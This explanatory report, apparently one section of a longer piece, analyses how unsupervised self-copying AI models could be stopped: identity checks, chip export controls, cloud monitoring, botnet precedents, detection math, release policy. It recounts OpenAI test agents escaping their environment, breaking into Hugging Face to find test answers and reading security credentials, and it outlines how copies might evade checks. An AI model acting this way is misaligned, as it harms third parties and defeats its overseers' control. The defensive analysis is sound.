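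The rule does not appear to have taken effect. The public comment period closed in April 2024, and *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, still described the rule as a proposal in May 2026. Providers will have a year to comply once the department publishes a final version, so even a rule published in December 2026 would not have required them to check anyone until December 2027.

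Another American rule already requires some customer checks, but its purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) announced the rule in November to stop this, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

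Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. They must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before supplying the chips. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers.

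The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low, since an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But it is very high for unsupervised copies, because a data centre could run about 375 copies of the model Palisade used, at two GPUs each, before reaching it. A restriction on companies based in China also wouldn't cover a copy with no operator, because such a copy isn't a company.

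The November rule may still make foreign data centres more careful about their customers. It is less certain that the rule will survive. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access and that Congress has not passed it, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose everything in the rule.

TechCrunch made the case for identity checks in a late-2026 report on self-replication, summarised by the Albanian news site Albeu. Renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, and both are hard to provide without human help. The early-2025 models that UK AISI tested in RepliBench had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods, but newer models may do better.

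An agent can get past the check if a willing person passes it on the agent's behalf, or if the agent uses a stolen account whose owner has already passed. An agent that breaks into a machine avoids the check entirely. How much the checks slow the spread of copies therefore depends on what share of them would otherwise have run on rented servers. In the earlier example, each copy makes an average of two more. If half of these run on rented servers, checks that stop 90% of rentals would lower the reproduction number from 2 to 1.1, so the population would still grow. If all the copies had to rent, the same checks would lower it to 0.2.

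That calculation assumes that copies turned away by one provider don't try something else. Some would probably go to a provider outside American control or put more effort into breaking in, so the benefit would be smaller. But a check also leaves a record, and even a false name can help investigators link several accounts.

### Export controls and chip location checks

Export controls could also deny unsupervised copies refuge in countries that don't cooperate with other governments. If smugglers bring thousands of advanced chips into such a country, a copy running there may be beyond the reach of anyone who wants to shut it down. To prevent this, exporters need to know that chips have reached their intended destination and stayed there.

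A location check can estimate a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but it may not show which side of a border a chip is on if the chip is close to it.

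The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

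Even if it passes, the act may not require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections at predictable times would let a smuggler move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, though the department could write stricter rules of its own. The requirement also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so chips that stay in the United States are exempt.

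In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly questioned whether tracking is possible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

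Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This suggests that tracking works for customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence about whether the software could withstand tampering by a smuggler who owns the chip and has plenty of time.

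The bigger weakness of location checks for controlling unsupervised copies is that they don't show what a chip is running. A GPU in its approved data centre would pass every location check even while running an unsupervised copy. The checks could make it easier to reach the people who can switch a chip off, but someone would first have to notice the copy.

The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. That could slow Chinese developers' training of new models, including open-weight models that a copy might use. It would do little to stop copies of existing models, because they can run on older chips.

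### Monitoring by cloud providers

A cloud provider can cut off a copy if it recognises one. It can see how heavily a customer uses its chips, how much data goes in and out, and how the customer pays. It usually can't see what the customer's model is writing without looking into private data, and some data-centre chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the provider can't read it. A company that rents out access to a model can more easily see what the model writes, because the text passes through its systems.

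Neither of the American rules on cloud customers requires providers to look for unsupervised copies. The 2024 proposal would make providers report foreign customers they know are training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but not customers who only run such models. The November 2026 rule focuses on who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but companies must file a report with BIS to use the exemption. BIS therefore relies on what companies declare about how the chips are used, and those declarations won't reveal an unsupervised copy.

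Looking for copies would also produce many false alarms, because a copy uses a rented GPU much as a legitimate AI agent does. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers with small GPU servers, and 10 of these are unsupervised copies. A test that catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other customers would flag 9 copies and about 1,000 innocent customers. The provider couldn't simply disconnect everyone it flagged, since more than 99% of them would be innocent.

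The company could, however, use the test to decide which customers to contact. A large company can feasibly ask a thousand customers to show that a person is in charge of their server, and most customers could do so in a few minutes. Monitoring and identity checks work better together here, because an AI agent can answer an email but would find it harder to produce the person whose identity it used to open the account.

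Some governments are starting to collect information on larger facilities. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures could expose a secret training centre or a very large group of copies in one building, but a few copies would not be noticeable in the totals.

### What scarce hardware still prevents

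Even imperfect hardware controls add to the practical difficulties that copies already face. If a data-centre GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, for example, a copy running on two GPUs needs $96 a day to stay online. To support itself and one new copy until the new one earns its own money, it needs $192 a day. Some people make that much online, but a copy would also have to avoid attention from payment companies, and a single week of low earnings could take it offline.

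A copy can run on stolen computing power without paying, but it has to find suitable machines. Palisade built a public simulator to show how its results might scale up. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that, in the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 working copies in 12 hours. At two GPUs per copy, these would need 26,000 data-centre GPUs, which would cost over $800 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s. All of these GPUs would have to be reachable and poorly defended. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of such targets, and Palisade describes its result as an upper limit.

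Copies can avoid this shortage by running on household devices, but they are then extremely slow. A hosted model that writes 50 tokens a second produces as much text in 11 minutes as Anthropic's 15 TV boxes could in a day. A copy on such devices could probably still send spam or probe for weak passwords, but it would need months for work that a copy on good hardware could finish in a day. So restricting fast chips could reduce the harm each copy does, even where it doesn't reduce the number of copies.

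Large operations are also fairly easy to notice if they are in one place. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 26,000 of them would use about 18 megawatts, not including cooling. A utility company would notice a new customer of that size. If the same GPUs were scattered among thousands of owners, each owner would see only a small increase in electricity use, and a copy that took over chips already running at full power might add nothing to the bill.

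An AI agent would have the least trouble getting hardware inside an AI company. Albeu reports that Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be more likely in an environment that people have already set up to run powerful models. An agent there doesn't need to rent a server, pass an identity check or search for GPUs, because the chips, software and weights are already in place and the company pays the bills.

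But a developer has advantages over a government or an ordinary cloud provider. It owns or rents the chips, knows which jobs it has approved and can inspect what each machine is running. It could regularly compare the running jobs with the approved ones and stop any that nobody can account for. This would be much easier than tracking gaming cards around the world, and it would protect the newest models, which outsiders can't yet download.

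## Whether copies can be found and removed once they spread

If no weights have left a developer's machines, shutting down a copy there removes it for good. When copies run on other people's machines, somebody has to find each one and get the machine's owner to act. Past outbreaks of self-spreading programs suggest that defenders can often stop the growth and take control away from the operators, but rarely remove every infection. That may be enough to keep a population of AI copies small, but it isn't enough if even one surviving copy is unacceptable.

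### Conficker, Mirai and Kimwolf

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. By January 2009, the security company F-Secure estimated that it was on about 9 million computers. The worm checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions, so a coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators lost most of their control over the infected computers, but the worm stayed on them.

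Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured the clean-up of Conficker in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after the coalition stepped in, even though its creators had abandoned it. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found that these had no visible effect. If F-Secure's estimate is taken as the peak, infections halved about every two years.

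At that rate, the average infection may have lasted two or three years, so fast removal can't explain why Conficker stopped growing. More likely, it ran short of computers to infect as people installed Microsoft's fix or replaced old machines. In terms of the reproduction number (R), the success rate fell far enough to offset very slow removal.

The Mirai malware, which appeared in August 2016, shows that fast removal can also be insufficient. It spread to cameras, routers and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Restarting a device cleared the infection, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if its password was still the same. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017 to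 creating Mirai. By then its code had been public for over a year, and other people were running their own versions.

Aisuru, which emerged in late 2024, descends from that code. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that Aisuru's operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, a variant that could also reach devices inside home networks. Kimwolf mostly infects cheap Android TV boxes, the kind of device on which Anthropic's researchers ran a language model. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) puts the botnets' combined size at well over two million Android devices.

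Defenders attacked Kimwolf in several ways. The network company Lumen blocked more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers over four months. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread, which slowed its spread somewhat. But on 3 February Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered a new version that the developers had changed in response to takedown efforts in December.

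In March the American authorities, with help from Canada and Germany, acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which had hijacked more than three million devices in total, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets*. CyberScoop reports that the operation disrupted the servers that controlled the botnets. This stops the operators from using the devices but doesn't remove the malware from them. Canadian police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May.

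New devices can also arrive with malware already on them. Krebs on Security reports that in November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled another botnet, made up of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that ship with malicious software. A customer who replaces an infected box may buy another infected one.

Defenders had the most success against Conficker and Kimwolf when they cut the connection between infected devices and their operators. This would work against an AI agent that rents its model or directs other machines from a central server, but a full copy doesn't need to wait for instructions. Abandoned Conficker infections did little except try to spread, while an abandoned AI copy could continue with its task. Defenders would therefore have to remove full copies from individual machines, a slow job that they never finished with Conficker.

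### What makes an AI copy easier or harder to find

An AI copy is far larger than a worm. Conficker's program took up well under a megabyte. Even the compressed Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. An AI model also has to do a lot of computation for every word it produces, while a worm can sit on a computer for years using little of the processor.

Owners of data-centre GPUs have good reason to notice a hijacking, because the chips are expensive and customers are usually paying to use them. Those customers will complain if a hijacked GPU slows down their work. An AI copy in a data centre might therefore last only days or weeks, while one on TV boxes that nobody checks might last as long as a Conficker infection did. Because copies on household devices run so slowly, the ones hardest to remove may also be the least harmful.

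Fixed defences are less reliable against an AI agent. Antivirus software has traditionally checked files against a list of known malicious ones, but the weights of a popular open-weight model are a legitimate file that many people have on purpose. An agent may also change its methods when one stops working. Kimwolf's human developers released a changed version within about two months of the December takedown efforts. An AI agent might adapt faster, and separate copies might adapt in different ways.

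Defenders can look for suspicious activity without knowing which model is responsible. They can investigate unapproved computing jobs, large unexplained transfers and unrecognised accounts. These checks also catch human intruders, so a company has reason to pay for them even if it doubts that AI copies will ever spread.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Two mathematical results seem to suggest that detection is hopeless. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist who did early research on computer viruses, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. His argument supposes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

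1. The detector can examine any program and always determines correctly whether it will spread.
2. Somebody writes a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. It spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus.
3. The detector is therefore wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so it was not perfect.

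Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied similar reasoning to advanced AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They imagine a program that harms people as soon as it finishes some calculation. Predicting whether the program will do harm requires knowing whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so none can determine for every program whether it is harmful. Because a superintelligent AI could in principle run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could guarantee its containment by checking in advance what it will do.

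Both proofs are correct, but they concern a method that works on every possible program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Defenders don't need all three. A company can refuse to run any program it hasn't approved, which will block some harmless programs but avoids having to judge unfamiliar ones. It can also watch programs while they run. A hosting company can switch off the server if it sees a customer's agent copying itself, without having to predict beforehand whether the agent would.

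Keeping R below 1 is a much easier target than perfect detection. Suppose defenders find some copies quickly and miss others for longer:

R = new copies per day × (share found × days they last + share missed × days they last)

In the earlier example, each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day. If defenders find 90% of copies after one day and the other 10% last 30 days, R = 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30) = 0.78. The population shrinks even though defenders miss one copy in ten.

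If the same 90% of copies are found after a day but the rest last 1,000 days, R is about 20. Defenders would then have to find more than 99.6% of copies within a day to bring R below 1. So they may gain more by making sure no machine goes unchecked for years than by improving a detector that already finds most copies.

The calculation also assumes that defenders miss copies at random. If they miss a copy because of a trait it passes on, they will tend to miss its successors too. In the 30-day example, a line of copies that defenders always miss has an R of 0.2 × 30 = 6, and it would soon make up most of the population. Defenders would have to keep changing their methods, much as doctors switch drugs when bacteria become resistant. Neither proof shows whether defenders could do this fast enough.

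### How long it took to notice the agents at Hugging Face

The best public evidence on real detection times comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). They were not trying to spread copies of themselves, but the defenders faced much the same problem of noticing an agent and finding whoever could turn it off.

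Most of the dates below are from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed the agents' internet access in May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from the test environment, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds unusual activity on an internal server after an outage and rebuilds the server |
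| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and contacts Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the main model's family |
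| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it didn't know whose they were, and only OpenAI could turn them off. OpenAI's employees were unaware of the break-in for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

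OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, and the company began stopping the test runs less than six hours later, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. If each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, a copy that lasts eight days makes 1.6 on average (R = 1.6), while one that lasts two days makes 0.4. If these agents had been copying themselves at that rate, their number would have grown under OpenAI's eight-day response but not under Hugging Face's two-day response.

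The delay looks worse counted from May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet about eight weeks before the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The July rebuild, also an attempt at removal, failed within two days. People can detect an agent's activity without understanding how serious it is, so a test of detection should measure the time until someone takes effective action.

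OpenAI had nearly ideal conditions because it controlled the model and the test environment, and could order its own staff to shut everything down. It still took ten days from the alert to find and stop the last related version. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A company that relies on a single monitoring tool could lose it during an incident the tool is supposed to detect.

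OpenAI locked down the main model's weights and later moved them to restricted storage. It does not appear to have reported that any weights left the company, but this does not show that none did.

Help Net Security reports that leading closed models from Western companies refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model, run on its own machines, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Restrictions that keep capable models from defenders could therefore let a copy survive longer.

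OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so typical detection times could be longer than the known ones.

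### Why it matters who is responsible

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were investigating the same incident partly because both had found the same stolen credentials. Without that match, Hugging Face might have spent longer looking for a human attacker. In a larger attack, a government might have to respond before anyone knew whether a person was behind it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND tested this. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former American officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents nobody controlled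 were responsible for the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A wrong guess could therefore provoke a country whose help was essential, while the copies continued to spread.

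Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down selected ones. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, along with backup systems, secure communications and a private channel to China.

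RAND wrote the scenario and chose how far the agents had spread, so the exercise does not show how likely such an attack is or whether these measures would work. RAND also gave participants the right answer after a week, while real investigators might take longer or never be sure. The exercise is more useful for showing that even experienced officials could not say which systems they would turn off or how, which a government can work out in advance at fairly low cost.

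### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers how the United States might respond if copies of an AI system had spread around the world and ordinary removal had failed. He examines three extreme responses that the country might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He assumes that the system threatens humanity or the survival of the government and can function without human maintenance, which is far beyond anything in the copying experiments.

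One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong effects from one detonation would cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can predict how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings.

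Even a successful electromagnetic pulse could harm people more than the AI system, since they would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. He thinks authorities would do better to cut the power to a data centre or region if they know which machines to target.

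Another option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for copies to spread or coordinate. Vermeer thinks the most tractable way to do this is to turn off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are based in the United States. But many networks keep their own records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

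Disconnecting the physical network would be harder still. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and at least 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, as well as satellites and private links. A shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services while leaving every existing copy running. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

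Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. The other would hunt for copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, partly because the defenders' AI could run on whole data centres while the rogue copies would have to use whatever machines they could find. But both tools are speculative. A tool with enough freedom to beat the rogue system might itself escape control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak.

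A similar idea was tried in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help. An AI version might be better designed, but digital vermin would by definition still copy themselves onto machines without the owners' consent. Vermeer suggests building in a way to switch them off, though he notes that the rogue system might find and use it.

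He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat a dangerous AI system once it has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is essential. His conclusion doesn't apply to every outbreak. He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to particular data centres, which are the obvious responses to a few hundred copies of modest ability. He also excluded anything that requires long negotiations during a crisis, but points out that governments could prepare joint responses beforehand. If hosting companies and governments agreed in advance who may order a shutdown and how to carry it out across borders, they could start removing copies while there were still few.

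## What restricting distribution costs research

If a developer never publishes a model's weights, nobody has to track down downloaded copies, but outside researchers can study the model only through an interface that accepts text and returns answers. This rules out some research that could show how dangerous the model is, including most experiments on self-copying.

### What researchers can do with weights

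*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several levels of access. Black-box access lets a researcher choose inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the researcher has the weights and can also examine the model's internal computation, train it further and copy it. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer made the model, such as its training data and the results of internal tests.

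A researcher with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Rare failures are easy to miss, especially backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers also test the model together with any filters the developer has put around it, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. The difference matters for self-copying because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

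Further training can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. If a model does a task well after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Some developers of closed models let customers train a model through an interface, but the developer decides which training methods customers may use and can charge for them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because black-box tests work on every kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than stronger access. These are good reasons to test a hosted product this way. But an unsupervised copy would run without the developer's filters, so tests through the interface may not show how that copy would behave.

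Researchers who have the weights can also repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that closed developers regularly retire models, and outsiders can then no longer check published results about them. Researchers with the weights also don't need the developer's permission to run an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the toxic speech.

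Researchers can't answer every question with a model's weights alone. To find out whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, for example, they need its training data, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

Pan and colleagues, Air and colleagues, and Zhou and Freeman all used open-weight models in their self-copying experiments, because an agent can copy only a file it can read. Publishing the weights gave the agents something to copy, but if the weights had not been published, only the developers could have tested whether an AI model can copy itself, and outsiders would have had to trust their results.

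### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk of misuse it adds beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For self-copying, an evaluator could apply them roughly like this:

1. Specify the threat, such as a criminal group that launches copies of the model on hijacked servers.
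2. Estimate the risk that exists without the new model, from ordinary worms and from open-weight models already available.
3. Examine existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring.
4. Measure what the release would add, for example by giving the new model and older ones the same copying test.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

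Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. A study might show that a model could explain something dangerous but not check whether a web search would do just as well. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the risk was low.

NTIA (2024), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reached a similar conclusion that July. It recommended monitoring the risks of open weights while preparing to act, rather than restricting or promoting them. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA limited its advice to the systems available at the time, and it wrote before Pan, Air and their colleagues published their copying results. Monitoring also has a weakness, because nobody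 can recall published weights and a government that discovers a danger in one model can only restrict later ones.

Marginal risk changes as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites, warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Suppose copies of today's best open-weight model have a reproduction number (R) of 0.5, and each new release raises it by 10%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but the eighth release would raise R to 1.07 and the number of copies would start to grow. To catch this, evaluators would have to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest rival.

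The same international report says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, so it does not argue for a general ban. Neither does the framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is hard to reconcile with Palisade's tests, in which closed models could spread only by installing an open-weight one, although no agent escaped on its own. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in open release.

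Most of the recent official positions support making open release safer without forbidding it. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models. According to a press release from the research company AE Studio (2026), he also named the company's joint work with Anthropic as a promising way to make such models safer in his July 2026 statement. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, Meta acknowledges in its safety framework that methods for monitoring models after release are still underdeveloped. That is a problem for NTIA's approach, which depends on monitoring.

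A Chinese national standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on safety rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. The European Union requires developers of open models that pose systemic risks to test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who substantially changes such a model can take on a developer's duties. As the framework describes them, these measures mostly concern how developers publish weights, and they can't control a copy that has no operator.

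### Options between open and closed

Restricting distribution hinders research more when more developers do it. If one company keeps its weights private, anyone, including researchers, can usually get a comparable open-weight model about half a year later. If all developers did the same, researchers would lose much more, but the restriction would also prevent far more copies.

The options below assume that a developer follows them and that nobody steals the weights.

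| Option | Research that survives | Spread it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Early tests by selected partners, then everything once the weights are public | Copies made before the last stage |
| Structured access | Study of the model's internals and further training, in a controlled setting | All downloads |
| Download for vetted researchers | Nearly everything, but only for approved people | Public downloads, until a recipient leaks the weights |
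| Delay until defenders have prepared | Everything, but later | Copies during the delay, and later ones that the new defences stop |
| Release below a capability threshold | Everything on weaker models | Copies of models above the threshold |

Z.AI used staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the danger of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an interface. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some warning and Z.AI a chance to stop the release, though the model still became public. Staged release is most useful if the developer decides beforehand what result would make it stop. Moonshot made stopping harder for itself by fixing a release date for Kimi K3 in advance.

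Structured access preserves more research than the usual black-box interface. Casper and colleagues describe a version called "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. A developer can provide this through a specially built interface or at a secure research site, backed by legal agreements. Researchers could then study the model's internals and train it further. But they would still need permission, and the developer could retire the model. Self-copying would also be difficult to test, because the agent has to copy the weights, and the developer would have to allow this inside an isolated facility.

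If vetted researchers may download the weights, they can do such tests themselves, but each recipient adds a chance of a leak. LLaMA leaked this way after Meta shared its weights with approved researchers. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This option therefore suits a small group studying a model whose leak would be bad but tolerable.

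Waiting to release a model until defenders are ready delays research but doesn't prevent it. A developer could, for example, wait until the companies that host rented servers have shown in an exercise that they can find and remove a copy within two days. This is better than choosing a date and hoping defenders will be ready by then. But the developer may have no way to make them prepare, and the delay achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

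A capability threshold depends on what evaluators measure. The framework recommends a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't supervise their use. It also recommends that developers test what a skilled and well-funded group could make the model do through further training. The developer would suspend the release if the model crossed a red line. If the model fell in a middle zone, the developer would restrict access or release it in stages.

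The framework also recommends lighter testing for models well below the frontier. That would be a mistake for self-copying, because even a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself. A threshold for self-copying should be based on direct tests of that ability, regardless of how capable the leading models are.

Researchers can use weaker models to develop many methods for examining a model's internals. But they can't be sure that a result from a weaker model holds for a stronger one, particularly if the stronger model can do something new. A threshold for restricting distribution would therefore hinder research on the most dangerous abilities more than other research. Structured access to models above the threshold would allow some of that research to continue.

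### Whether an open model can still be controlled

Developers could avoid much of this trade-off if they could build tamper-proof restrictions into a model's weights. Several groups have tried this by training a finished model to resist changes, with poor results.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst result, including five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added special defences.

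They also cite a review that compared claims about such safeguards with independent tests. Researchers often report that their own safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other teams tested the best ones, they lasted only several hundred. Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have done no better. The framework reports that researchers undid leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

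#### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data instead, so that the model never learned it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. A two-stage filter, in which a second program checked documents containing suspicious terms, used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

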